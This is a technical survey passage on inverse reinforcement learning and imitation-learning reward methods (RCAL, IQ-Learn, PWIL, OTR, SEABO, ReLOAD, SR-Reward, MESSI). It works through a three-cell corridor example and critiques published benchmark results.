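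An expert who makes mistakes causes a more serious problem. Suppose the corridor expert goes right three times out of four. Its set is then {left, right} in every cell, the same as the random agent's. Exact IRL accepts only rewards that make every action optimal, including the all-zero reward, and relaxed IRL accepts any reward at all. The only evidence that this expert prefers going right is in the probabilities, which the framework discards. A large-margin classifier trained on the same recordings would still learn to go right, because it penalizes violations rather than forbidding them and right is the more common label.

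### RCAL: penalising the implied reward

The map also allows a classifier to take the dynamics into account without running IRL as a separate step. Every score function implies a reward, so a learner can prefer score functions whose implied rewards look plausible. Piot and colleagues had built this idea into an algorithm in 2014, called Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning (RCAL). It minimises

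J(q) + (λ/N) Σⱼ | q(sⱼ, aⱼ) − γ maxₐ q(s′ⱼ, a) |

Here J is the large-margin loss on the expert set, without its penalty on large weights. The sum runs over the N transitions of the sampled set, which includes the expert's transitions. Each term is the absolute value of the reward that the scores imply for one transition, and λ sets how strongly these rewards are penalised. The learned policy takes the highest-scoring action.

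The penalty reflects an assumption that the expert's true reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. That assumption came from *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), where IRL outperformed classification mainly when the true reward was sparse.

An absolute-value penalty is the same for ten rewards of 0.1 as for one reward of 1. A squared penalty is ten times smaller for the ten small rewards, so it favours spreading the reward out. The absolute penalty favours placing reward where each unit has the most effect. A reward at a goal raises the value of every state on the way there, so it can make the expert's actions more valuable than the alternatives in many states at once.

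The corridor shows this effect when the sampled set contains each of the six combinations of cell and action once and γ = 0.9. All three score functions below give right a lead of at least 1 in every cell, so the margin loss is zero for each and only the penalty distinguishes them.

| Cell | Action | Flat scores | Reward | One-reward scores | Reward | Lowest-penalty scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
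| 1 | right | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 1 | left | 0 | −0.9 | 9 | 0 | 3.74 | −0.53 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.1 | 11.11 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | −0.9 | 9 | 0 | 4.26 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 0.1 | 12.35 | 1.235 | 5.85 | 0.58 |
| 3 | left | 0 | −0.9 | 10 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| | **Average penalty** | | **0.50** | | **0.21** | | **0.19** |

The flat scores imply a nonzero reward for all six pairs. The one-reward scores imply a single reward, for going right in cell 3, and cut the penalty by more than half. Halving that reward and adding a small punishment for going left in cell 1 makes the penalty slightly lower still. The reward in cell 3 does little to favour going right in cell 1, because going left there delays the reward by only one step.

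The true reward is 1 for either action in cell 3. It has to be scaled up to 1.235 to reach a lead of 1 everywhere, which makes its average penalty 0.41. RCAL's criterion therefore ranks it below two wrong rewards, whose absolute values have a smaller sum. The wrong rewards are still more useful than the flat scores. If the controller is rewired as before, so that the two actions swap, an agent that optimises the one-reward solution moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2, because pressing "right" in cell 3 earns the reward but now leads to cell 2. Starting from cell 1, it earns 4.26 under the true reward, compared with 0 for the flat scores and a best possible result of 8.1.

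RCAL itself lacks this benefit because it returns a policy. An agent following that policy would keep pressing "right" and end up in cell 1. Geist lists this sensitivity to changed dynamics as a drawback of RCAL and other methods that estimate no reward.

### Random transitions and missing alternatives

RCAL's penalty uses one recorded next state at a time, so when transitions are random it can be positive even where the true reward is 0. In the slippery corridor, a move to the right fails half the time. With a true reward of 1 in cell 3, the reward for going right from cell 2 is 0. But the value of cell 2 is 8.18 and that of cell 3 is 10, so the implied reward is −0.82 when the move succeeds and 0.82 when it fails. CSI's regression averages the two and gets 0, while RCAL takes absolute values first and gets a penalty of 0.82.

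Piot and colleagues show that, in the limit of many samples, the penalty is at least as large as the average absolute reward, so a small penalty guarantees a small reward. The converse fails, because a perfectly sparse reward can have a large penalty if the next state may be good or bad by chance. RCAL therefore also favours scores that differ little between those states.

RCAL can run on the expert set alone, but the penalty then constrains the scores very little. If the expert's action scores 0 in every state and all other actions score −1, both the margin loss and the penalty on the expert's transitions are zero, whatever the dynamics. The implied reward is again 0 for the expert's action and −1 for the others, and no other scores can achieve a lower loss. If the penalty helps in this setting, it must be through how the scores generalise between states. When the data also include transitions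 in which someone takes other actions, this solution no longer has zero loss, because each −1 adds to the penalty.

### Boosting with classification trees

The criterion is not convex, because it takes the absolute value of a difference that includes a maximum. For example, a state-action pair may have a score of 0 and lead to a state with two actions. If those actions score (0, −2) or (−2, 0), the best score and the penalty are both 0. At the midpoint, (−1, −1), the best score is −1 and the penalty is 0.9. A convex function cannot be positive between two points where it is zero. A descent method may therefore stop at a local minimum, and Piot and colleagues give no guarantee that it will reach the global one.

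They minimise the criterion by boosting, which builds the score function as a weighted sum of many simple functions. Each round works as follows:

1. In every expert state, find the action that maximises score plus margin. If it is not the expert's action, its score should fall and the expert's should rise.
2. For every sampled transition with a positive implied reward, the score of the recorded pair should fall and the best score at the next state should rise. For a negative implied reward, both directions reverse.
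3. Train a classification tree to predict these directions from the state and action, with +1 for "fall" and −1 for "rise". Examples from step 1 have weight 1. Those from step 2 have weight λ times the ratio of expert to sampled transitions, with a further factor γ for the next state.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a step size and subtract it from the scores.

In the corridor, with one expert transition per cell, all scores start at 0. The implied rewards are zero, so only the margin affects the first tree, which raises the scores for going right and lowers those for going left. With a step size of 1, right scores 1 and left scores −1 in every cell. The margin loss is now zero, but the average penalty is 1.0, so only the penalty affects the second tree. This tree lowers the score of going right in cells 1 and 2 and raises all the others, including right in cell 3. With a step size of ½,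 right scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and left scores −0.5 throughout. The margin loss is still zero, and the penalty has fallen to 0.65. After two rounds, right scores highest in cell 3, although nothing in the data labelled that cell as special.

The learning algorithm selects which properties of the state and action each tree splits on, so the user does not have to supply the list of features that SCIRL and relative entropy IRL require. The finished trees serve as the features.

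### Highway and random control problems

Piot and colleagues compared RCAL with four methods: boosted classification (RCAL with λ = 0), a plain classification tree (on only one of the two tasks), SCIRL and relative entropy IRL. The last two each produced a reward, which a batch algorithm, least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), then turned into a policy. LSPI alternates between using linear regression on features to estimate action values from recorded transitions, and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. RCAL used 30 trees, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 throughout. The score was the share of the expert's value that the learned policy lost under the true reward, averaged over all states.

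The first task was the highway simulator that Klein and colleagues had used. The learner received 5 expert trajectories of varying length, up to several hundred steps, and the results are averages over 100 datasets. The second task used structured Garnets, which are randomly generated Markov decision processes. Each had 2 to 5 dimensions with up to 10 values per dimension, so up to 100,000 states, and between 1 and 10 actions. An action led to several states close to one another, as in a noisy physical system. A tenth of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The results are averages over 100 Garnets, with 100 single expert trajectories for each.

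Both tasks had a version with expert data only and one with 100 random trajectories of 10 steps added.

| Task | Added random transitions | RCAL against boosted classification | IRL methods with LSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | None | Better | Poor, LSPI did not converge |
| Highway | 1,000 | Much better | SCIRL about equal to RCAL |
| Garnets | None | Slightly better | Poor and highly variable |
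| Garnets | 1,000 | Much better | Worse than RCAL |

The comparison with boosted classification is more informative because the two algorithms differ only in the penalty. On the Garnets, the gain from the penalty was slight when it covered only the expert's transitions and large when it also covered random ones. This fits the argument that a penalty on expert data alone can be satisfied without any trade-off.

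The IRL results in this comparison reflect LSPI more than the learned rewards. On the highway, LSPI had a separate feature for each of the 3,645 state–action pairs, so it had no data on actions the expert never took. Piot and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of non-expert data. SCIRL's rewards for this simulator had produced good policies when Klein and colleagues optimised them with the true dynamics, so the rewards are unlikely to have been the main problem. With 1,000 random transitions, LSPI converged and SCIRL matched RCAL, though RCAL reached that level with less expert data and with 30 trees instead of 3,645 features.

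Piot and colleagues attribute the poor IRL results on the Garnets to the size of some problems and to unsuitable features. The features were Gaussian bumps centred on recorded states, so they covered only states near the data. In the largest problems, 1,000 random transitions include at most 0.1% of the million state–action pairs. RCAL has the practical advantage of avoiding this second stage, but the experiment does not show that its scores contain better information about the task.

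Both tasks had sparse rewards, which matches the assumption behind the penalty. Geist reports that RCAL generally outperformed classification and IRL in settings that favoured one or the other, but that RCAL has no theoretical guarantee.

The settings also limited how sparse the implied reward could be. Each tree outputs 1 or −1, and the step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to just under 4 over 30 trees, so no score can exceed 4 in size. With γ = 0.99, a delay of one step lowers a state's value by about 1%, so a single reward in the corridor would need scores of about 100 for moving right to lead by 1. The trees could satisfy the margin only with scores that also imply many small negative rewards for other actions. The improvement over boosted classification is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty helps the policy than that RCAL finds a sparse reward.

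The later article compared IRL algorithms derived from the set-policy framework with methods that Piot and colleagues call trajectory-matching. Trajectory-matching methods, which include apprenticeship learning and relative entropy IRL, look for a reward whose optimal policy produces trajectories like the expert's. Piot and colleagues report that the set-policy algorithms outperformed both standard IRL and standard imitation, and gave more robust solutions. The highway results suggest that any such ranking may depend on the data available for turning rewards into policies, since adding 1,000 random transitions moved SCIRL from poor to competitive using the same batch solver.

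### IQ-Learn: a soft version of the map

Garg and colleagues credit Piot, Geist and Pietquin, along with a 2010 paper by Dvijotham and Todorov, with noticing the equivalence between IRL and imitation through an operator similar to their own. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), uses the soft form of the inverse Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

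The matching policy takes each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A single function Q therefore determines both a reward and its optimal policy. Adversarial imitation learning trains the two against each other, whereas IQ-Learn optimises only Q. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in Q, so it has no inferior local optima when Q is a table. With continuous actions, the sum in V is impractical to compute, so the algorithm again trains a separate policy alongside Q.

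The soft version also uses the probabilities that set-policies discard. For the expert who goes right three times out of four, it rates right higher than the other action by ln 3, about 1.1, whereas exact IRL would rate the two equally.

IQ-Learn minimises a distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, and the constraint or penalty on the reward determines which distance. Garg and colleagues found total variation less effective in their experiments and the Wasserstein distance hard to stabilise on complex tasks. Their online results therefore use the χ² divergence, which comes from a penalty of α times the squared reward.

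That version of the objective, to be maximised, is

E[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

The first and last averages are over the expert's transitions, and s₀ is a starting state. When the data were fixed, estimating the middle term from starting states led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues therefore used an identity that holds for the discounted visits of any policy, (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] = E[V(s) − γV(s′)], and took the right-hand average over the expert's transitions too. The γV(s′) terms cancel, which leaves a quantity to minimise:

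−E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

Since Q(s, a) − V(s) is the log-probability of the expert's action, the first term is the ordinary loss of a probabilistic classifier. The second term penalises the square of the implied reward. Offline IQ-Learn therefore closely resembles RCAL, but with a softer classification loss and squares in place of absolute values. Garg and colleagues list RCAL among the special cases they recover. They also note that the formula matches the objective of conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, with all rewards set to zero.

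Offline IQ-Learn shares imitation's weakness on expert-only data. Suppose Q in the corridor is 0 for right and −M for left. As M grows, the expert's actions become certain and their implied rewards go to 0, so both terms approach zero, the lowest possible value. The implied reward for going left falls without limit. For a deterministic expert and a table of values, the ideal solution of offline IQ-Learn is therefore another restatement of the policy. After the rewiring, an agent that optimised this reward would press "right" and stay in cell 1. A neural network trained for a limited time does not reach this extreme, and its result depends on how it generalises.

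IQ-Learn did well as an imitation method. Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on three small control tasks against behavioural cloning, which copies the expert by supervised learning, and three other offline methods. With a single expert trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and came close on CartPole, a balancing task. They also tested an online version, which interacts with the environment, on a simulated humanoid. With one demonstration, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three earlier methods.

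There is less evidence on the rewards. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, a strong result for the dynamics in which the algorithm was trained. But Garg and colleagues state as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on those dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused when the environment changes.

Later work on softmax experts helps explain the limitation. The method of van der Laan and colleagues picks one of the many equivalent rewards by an explicit normalisation, whereas IQ-Learn picks one through its penalty on squared rewards. The resulting rewards explain the expert equally well, but neither selection rule identifies the reward the expert was actually pursuing.

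## Rewards computed as a distance to the demonstrations

A classifier trained on the expert's actions doesn't determine the relative value of different states, as the free constants in the corridor showed. A more direct approach uses a distance between state–action pairs, supplied by the user, and gives a pair less reward the further it is from what the expert did. This requires no transition function or reward features, but it does require a rule for choosing which part of a demonstration to compare each new pair with.

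### Matching visits in the corridor

A nearest-neighbour rule compares each of the agent's visits with the closest visit in the demonstration. Optimal transport uses all the demonstrated visits equally and picks the pairing with the lowest total distance. Segment matching compares visits at the same time step, the agent's first with the expert's first and so on, and uses the expert's last visit once the demonstration has run out.

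Take the demonstration 1, 2, 3 in the three-cell corridor, ignore the actions, and count neighbouring cells as one unit apart. The average costs per step are:

| Agent's cells | Nearest neighbour | Optimal transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that stays in cell 1 has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, the same as the expert, because cell 1 is part of the demonstration. Optimal transport matches only one of the agent's three visits to cell 1. It matches the other two to cells 2 and 3, at distances of 1 and 2, so the average distance is 1. But optimal transport ignores order, so an agent that walks the corridor backwards has a distance of 0. Segment matching penalises the backward walk, but also penalises an agent that completes the route at half the expert's speed.

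### Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, built a reward from the transport cost. Their method, PWIL, works on the primal form of the Wasserstein distance, so it matches visits directly and never searches for a separating reward. Suppose an episode contains T state–action pairs xᵢ and the expert set contains D pairs yⱼ. The distance is

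W = min over θ of Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) θ[i, j]

where θ[i, j] is the share of the agent's pair i that goes to the expert's pair j. Each agent pair has a total share of 1/T to place, and each expert pair has room for 1/D.

The best θ depends on the whole episode, so an agent that used it would get no reward until the episode ended. Dadashi and colleagues replace it with a greedy matching that they can compute at every step:

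1. At the start of an episode, give each expert pair a capacity of 1/D.
2. When the agent visits a pair, place its share of 1/T on the nearest expert pair that still has capacity. If that pair fills up, continue with the next nearest.
3. Multiply each share placed by its distance and add up the results to get the step's cost cᵢ.
4. Convert the cost into a reward, and carry the reduced capacities over to the next step.

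The greedy matching is a valid transport plan but not always the optimal one, so its total cost is an upper bound on W. It may match an early visit to an expert pair when saving that pair for a later visit would give a lower total. Dadashi and colleagues give a three-step example in which the greedy total is 7 and the optimal total is 5. In their experiments, the bound stayed close to the true distance.

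The reward is

rᵢ = α exp(−βT cᵢ / √(|S| + |A|))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of state and action dimensions, and α and β are both 5 in the locomotion experiments. The factor T cancels the 1/T in the shares, so the reward does not shrink as episodes get longer.

Because of the exponential, one large miss gives a higher return than several small ones with the same total distance, so an agent that maximises this reward does not exactly minimise the Wasserstein distance. In the corridor, the trajectories 1, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 2 both have a total distance of 2. With cell position as the only dimension, the formula gives 1, 2, 1 a return of about 10.0, because two visits match exactly and one misses by two cells. It gives 1, 1, 2 a return of only 5.07, because one visit matches and two miss by one cell each.

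PWIL is offline only in the weaker sense, since its policy learns by interaction. Its reward also depends on the episode so far. An agent that stays in cell 1 earns 5 on the first step, 0.03 on the second and almost nothing on the third, although its state has not changed. The reward is therefore not a function R(s, a) like those the earlier methods estimate, and it cannot be read as a description of what the expert wants.

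Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on six simulated robots with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations. They kept only one transition in 20 on all but the simplest robot, to make copying the expert's actions difficult. They trained for a million interactions, or 2.5 million for the humanoid, and mainly compared PWIL with discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial method. PWIL's final scores were better on four robots, similar on one and worse on one, though DAC learned from fewer interactions on three of the six.

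On the humanoid robot, PWIL's policies averaged over 7,000 points with one thinned-out demonstration, which means that the robot ran. Dadashi and colleagues point out that other work treats 5,000 points as success, and that a robot can score 5,000 by standing. IQ-Learn's humanoid score is not directly comparable with PWIL's, because IQ-Learn's expert scored well below 7,000. In a search over 729 settings for DAC on this robot, only 7 averaged more than 1,000 points.

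Part of PWIL's performance comes from using the demonstrations a second time. Before training, Dadashi and colleagues filled the learner's memory with 50,000 copies of expert pairs, each labelled with the maximum reward. Without these copies, performance dropped significantly on two robots. They also tested the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives expert pairs unlimited capacity, and scores fell significantly on three of the six robots. This is the corridor problem in a realistic task, but the other three robots learned without the capacity limit.

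### Labelling a recorded dataset

An offline learner in the strict sense can use the same idea in three steps: compute a distance-based reward for every transition in the sampled set, attach it as a label, and run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, did this with optimal transport reward labelling (OTR). Its inputs are complete trajectories without rewards and at least one demonstration. Since each recorded trajectory has already ended, OTR has no need for a greedy matching and can work out the transport plan for the whole trajectory. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) gives the reward as

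rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(oᵢ, oⱼ) μ*[i, j]

where oᵢ is the agent's observation at step i, oⱼ is the expert's at step j, c is the chosen cost and μ* is the best plan. With several demonstrations, the method uses the one closest to the trajectory.

A state's label still depends on the rest of its trajectory. Cell 1 gets a label of 0 in the trajectory 1, 2, 3. In 1, 1, 1, each of the three visits to cell 1 gets −1/3 if the plan splits the cost evenly among them. The offline algorithm that receives these labels treats them as noisy observations of one reward and averages them.

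SEABO, by Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, drops the transport problem. For each transition (s, a, s′) in the sampled set, it finds the nearest expert transition and measures the Euclidean distance d to it. The reward is

r = α exp(−βd / |A|)

with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the locomotion tasks. A search tree makes this fast, and labelling a million transitions takes about a minute on ordinary processors. SEABO also works on scattered transitions, whereas OTR needs whole trajectories. Including the next state removes the simplest failure in the corridor. Standing still in cell 1 produces a transition from 1 to 1, which is at least one unit from either of the expert's transitions.

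ReLOAD replaces the hand-chosen distance with the error of a neural network. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, start with a target network f that has random, fixed weights and converts a pair of successive states into a vector. They train a second network g to reproduce f's output on the expert's transitions only. The reward for any other transition is

r(s, s′) = −‖f(s, s′) − g(s, s′)‖²

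which they may also pass through an exponential. The method uses no expert actions. It assumes that g will be accurate near the expert's transitions and inaccurate elsewhere.

Chaudhary and Behera offer a theorem in support, but its proof fails. They assume that some set of non-expert transitions has a higher average error than the expert's, and then treat the average over all non-expert transitions as at least as high as the average over that set. Suppose the expert's average error is 1, a tenth of the non-expert transitions have an error of 2, and the rest have 0. The assumptions hold, but the non-expert average is only 0.2. Even a correct version would only compare averages, so it would not show that the reward ranks individual transitions properly. The evidence for ReLOAD therefore comes from its experiments.

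All three methods use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for offline reinforcement learning. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The datasets include nine for locomotion, six in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze (AntMaze), and eight in which a robot hand handles objects (Adroit). Each method trains its policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm designed to avoid actions absent from the data. The table gives total scores with a single demonstration.

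| Datasets | Comparison by | True rewards | OTR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Lyu and colleagues | 692.4 | 675.8 | SEABO 713.3 |
| Locomotion | Chaudhary and Behera | 692.4 | 685.6 | ReLOAD 733.2 |
| AntMaze | Lyu and colleagues | 378.0 | 384.0 | SEABO 400.8 |
| AntMaze | Chaudhary and Behera | 391.3 | 396.2 | ReLOAD 424.7 |
| Adroit | Lyu and colleagues | 116.4 | 122.2 | SEABO 153.6 |
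| Adroit | Chaudhary and Behera | 118.1 | 122.2 | ReLOAD 165.9 |

In their main locomotion comparison, Lyu and colleagues changed OTR to include actions. With states alone, OTR scored 685.6 and SEABO 707.6. They also ran PWIL's reward on the recorded data, where it scored 626.1 with actions but only 2.7 with states alone, which is no better than random. This failure is hard to attribute to matching only states, since OTR did well that way.

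A reward inferred from one demonstration can beat the true reward partly because the experimenters used the true rewards to choose the demonstration, taking the trajectory with the highest return in each dataset. The labels therefore point the learner to the best recorded behaviour, which it would otherwise have to find itself. The nine locomotion demonstrations have a total score of 785.2, which is higher than the total for the policies trained on SEABO's labels. Those policies beat the demonstration in only one of the nine datasets.

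The Adroit advantage is also less certain than it looks from the totals. SEABO beat the true reward by 37 points, and 35 of those came from two datasets in which the hand turns a pen. The standard deviations there are 12 and 15 points. On most of the other datasets, every method scored close to zero.

### SR-Reward: scoring the expert's future

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, use neither a sampled set nor a direct distance. Their reward comes from a successor representation, a vector that counts the features an agent will go on to visit:

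M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[M(s′, a′)]

Here φ combines learned features of the state with the action, and a′ is the expert's next action. M(s, a) is the same kind of quantity as the feature expectation μE(s, a) that SCIRL feeds to its classifier. SR-Reward uses the length of this vector, ‖M(s, a)‖, as the reward and trains no classifier.

The corridor does not support Azad and colleagues' interpretation of this length as a measure of how often the expert visits a state–action pair. With one feature per cell and γ = 0.9, the vectors for going right are (1, 0.9, 8.1), (0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 10), with lengths of 8.2, 9.1 and 10. Cell 2 gets a higher reward than cell 1, although the expert makes fewer discounted visits to it (0.9 against 1). The components add up to 10 for every cell, so the length depends only on how concentrated the future visits are. The reward still rises towards cell 3 because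 the expert's future visits become more concentrated as it approaches that cell, where it stays.

Nothing in the expert set fixes the reward for going left, and a neural network may guess too high. Azad and colleagues counter this with negative sampling. They add random noise to the expert's states and actions, and train the network to give each altered pair (s̃, ã) the reward

exp(−‖φ(s, a) − φ(s̃, ã)‖ / σ²) · ‖M(s, a)‖

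so the reward decays with distance from the demonstrations. This is the only place where SR-Reward uses a distance. The correction covers only the neighbourhood of the expert's pairs, and Azad and colleagues warn that an agent exploring online could still find overestimated rewards further away.

They used SR-Reward to train two offline algorithms on expert data from eight D4RL tasks and three robot manipulation tasks. The table shows results for one of the algorithms, SparseQL, and for behavioural cloning, with D4RL scores averaged over groups of four tasks.

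| Tasks | Behavioural cloning | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, average | 92.8 | 96.8 | 93.1 |
| Robot hand, average | 97.3 | 84.8 | 104.3 |
| Picking up a cube | 91.8 | not available | 96.7 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | not available | 71.0 |
| Turning a tap | 20.3 | not available | 51.6 |

The advantage over cloning is largest in the hardest manipulation tasks. But the evaluation was not strictly offline, because Azad and colleagues tested the policy in the simulator every 10,000 steps of each training run and kept the version with the highest return. A user with only recordings could not make that selection, so the published scores may be higher than such a user would get.

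### Is optimal transport necessary?

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026; revised from a version first posted in 2025) compares four labelling rules under the same conditions: OTR, TemporalOT, nearest-neighbour distance and segment matching. TemporalOT matches only steps that are close in time, and compares short runs of states instead of single ones. Nearest-neighbour distance and segment matching do not solve a transport problem. All four rules compare states without actions.

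The experiments used one demonstration for each of 23 D4RL datasets and two for each of nine online manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Dong and colleagues repeated the locomotion tests with a stronger offline algorithm, ReBRAC, tuned separately for each rule. The online scores are percentage success rates summed over the nine tasks.

| Setting | True reward | OTR | TemporalOT | Segment matching | Nearest neighbour |
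|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 709.1 | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 390.3 | 385.2 | 382.7 | 383.9 | 403.9 |
| Adroit, IQL | 147.9 | 137.1 | 139.9 | 133.7 | 129.0 |
| Locomotion, ReBRAC | 796.2 | 752.5 | 759.1 | 758.9 | 758.1 |
| Meta-World, online | 187.6 | 391.9 | 449.6 | 439.5 | 0 |

On recorded data, the simple rules did about as well as optimal transport, and sometimes better. Online, the nearest-neighbour rule never succeeded in any task. The true reward also did poorly online, because the learner received it only on success.

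The corridor explains the online failure. An exploring agent begins near the start of the demonstration, and if it stays there, the nearest-neighbour rule gives it as much reward as it gives the expert. Dong and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to the rule rewarding states that resemble some expert state but belong to the wrong phase of the task.

Recorded data limit loitering under the nearest-neighbour rule in two ways. An offline algorithm keeps its policy close to actions in the dataset, so it can learn to loiter only if the recordings contain loitering. The state of a walking robot also includes its speed, so a robot that stands still is far from every state of a demonstrator that runs. In the corridor, by contrast, the demonstration passes through every cell and the state contains only position, so the nearest-neighbour reward is the same everywhere and carries no information.

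Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of events is essential online. Their own numbers suggest that the limit on reusing demonstrated states matters more. OTR ignores order completely, yet it scored 391.9 where the nearest-neighbour rule scored 0. Taking account of time added only another 48 to 58 points. (Segment matching needed smoothing over neighbouring steps to get that far, and scored 413.4 without it.)

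Order may matter more in tasks whose steps the agent must complete in sequence. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) argues that the true reward for such a task depends on the history of the trajectory, which matching individual frames cannot capture. It adds that optimal transport does not force an agent to reach every subgoal. This is probably because the transport formula penalizes a missed subgoal only by its distance from where the agent went instead, so skipping a nearby one lowers the reward only slightly.

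Evidence is mixed on whether more demonstrations help. Dong and colleagues found that with up to 20 demonstrations, scores fell for OTR and the nearest-neighbour rule but not for the rules that account for time. Lyu and colleagues found small gains with ten demonstrations, from 713.3 to 716.1 for SEABO and from 685.6 to 694.2 for OTR. Lyu and colleagues tested only locomotion, whereas Dong and colleagues combined all the offline tasks.

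A distance reward is highest on the demonstration itself, so it gives a strong learner no incentive to do better than the demonstrator. The ReBRAC results show this limit for all four rules. With the true reward, ReBRAC scored about 40 points more than with any of the labels, and the three datasets for the two-legged "half-cheetah" robot account for at least 70% of the difference. In one of these datasets, the best recorded trajectory scores 45.0, policies trained on the labels scored between 44 and 51, and training on the true reward gave 65.6.

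Small differences in score between methods in this literature are weak evidence that one method is better. OTR with IQL scored 685.6 on locomotion in one set of experiments and 661.6 in another, while IQL with the true reward scored 692.4 and 709.1. These gaps between implementations are about as large as SEABO's lead over OTR.

### The choice of metric and scale

Every distance reward contains an assumption about which differences in behaviour matter. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cost function as the way to build knowledge of the task into a transport method. Choosing a cost function is similar to choosing the permitted set of rewards in the dual form, and the demonstrations alone don't determine which cost function to use.

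The most basic issue is that the distance depends on the units of each dimension. If a state contains a position that varies by 2 and a temperature that varies by 50, the plain Euclidean distance mostly reflects differences in temperature. PWIL therefore divides each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. When Dadashi and colleagues left this step out, performance fell significantly on five of the six robots.

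Dong and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It would be useless on the corridor's cell numbers because 1, 2 and 3 all point the same way, so the cosine distance between any two of them is 0. Chaudhary and Behera criticise OTR because users often have to choose between cosine and Euclidean distance for each environment.

Neither distance is likely to be very meaningful between the raw pixels of images. For a door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues used 25 human demonstrations to train a network to give similar outputs for frames from the same stage of the task, and measured distances between those outputs. PWIL then learned to open the door consistently, even though the door's position changed between episodes.

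An exponential reward, exp(−βd), adds another scale parameter, β. With β = 0.1, the rewards at distances of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.90 and 0.82, so good and bad behaviour are rewarded almost equally. With β = 5, they are 1, 0.007 and 0.00005, so behaviour close to the demonstrations gets almost as little reward as behaviour far from them. Lyu and colleagues tried β from 0.1 to 5 in SEABO and found that performance dropped at both ends of the range, with 0.5 or 1 a good compromise.

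Even adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best when an episode ends at the goal. Suppose every cell of the corridor earns 1, as under the nearest-neighbour rule, and the episode ends after one step in cell 3. With γ = 0.9, walking there earns 2.71, but staying in cell 1 forever earns 10. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these totals to −5.4 and −20, so reaching the goal becomes better. Chaudhary and Behera subtract 3 on AntMaze, and say that other labelling methods do something similar. The subtraction adds a preference for finishing early, which comes from knowledge about the task and not from the demonstration.

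### Similarity between trajectories as a penalty

A similarity function can also support an ordinary IRL method without serving as the reward. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add one to maximum entropy IRL. The 2026 date is that of a reposting, and the work first appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2015. Their algorithm, MESSI, takes l expert trajectories and u others of unknown quality, and assumes that similar trajectories should earn similar returns. It maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus λR(θ), where

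R(θ) = 1 / (2(l + u)) · Σ s(τ, τ′) (θ · f(τ) − θ · f(τ′))²

The sum covers all pairs of trajectories, f(τ) is the feature count of trajectory τ, and s is a similarity that the user provides. The default similarity is exp(−‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ).

In the corridor, the trajectories 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 2 have feature counts of (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0). With σ = 1, their similarity is 0.37, while the similarity between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 1 is 0.05. A reward of 1 for cell 3 puts the expert ahead of both alternatives by the same amount, but the gap to 1, 1, 2 contributes seven times as much to the penalty. Maximum margin planning similarly requires a smaller lead over routes that resemble the expert's.

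This assumption can be wrong. Two drives may have nearly identical feature counts even if one ends in a collision, and the penalty then pushes the negative reward for a collision towards zero. Audiffren and colleagues acknowledge that MESSI can do worse than maximum entropy IRL if the similarity function is unsuitable or if the additional trajectories contain nothing like the expert's behaviour. In a highway simulator and two gridworlds, they found that MESSI did better than maximum entropy IRL by using the additional trajectories.

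The update rule printed in the paper does not follow from this objective. It adds the squared differences in return to the weights, which adds a single number to a vector and has the wrong sign. The gradient of the penalty term is

−λ / (l + u) · Σ s(τ, τ′) [θ · (f(τ) − f(τ′))] (f(τ) − f(τ′))

and anyone implementing the method should use this expression.

MESSI computes a new policy from known transition probabilities in every iteration, so it still has to solve the control problem repeatedly. Its penalty, however, needs only feature counts from recorded trajectories. Relative entropy IRL already computes those counts for both of its datasets, so a user could add the same penalty to its objective without planning or collecting new data.

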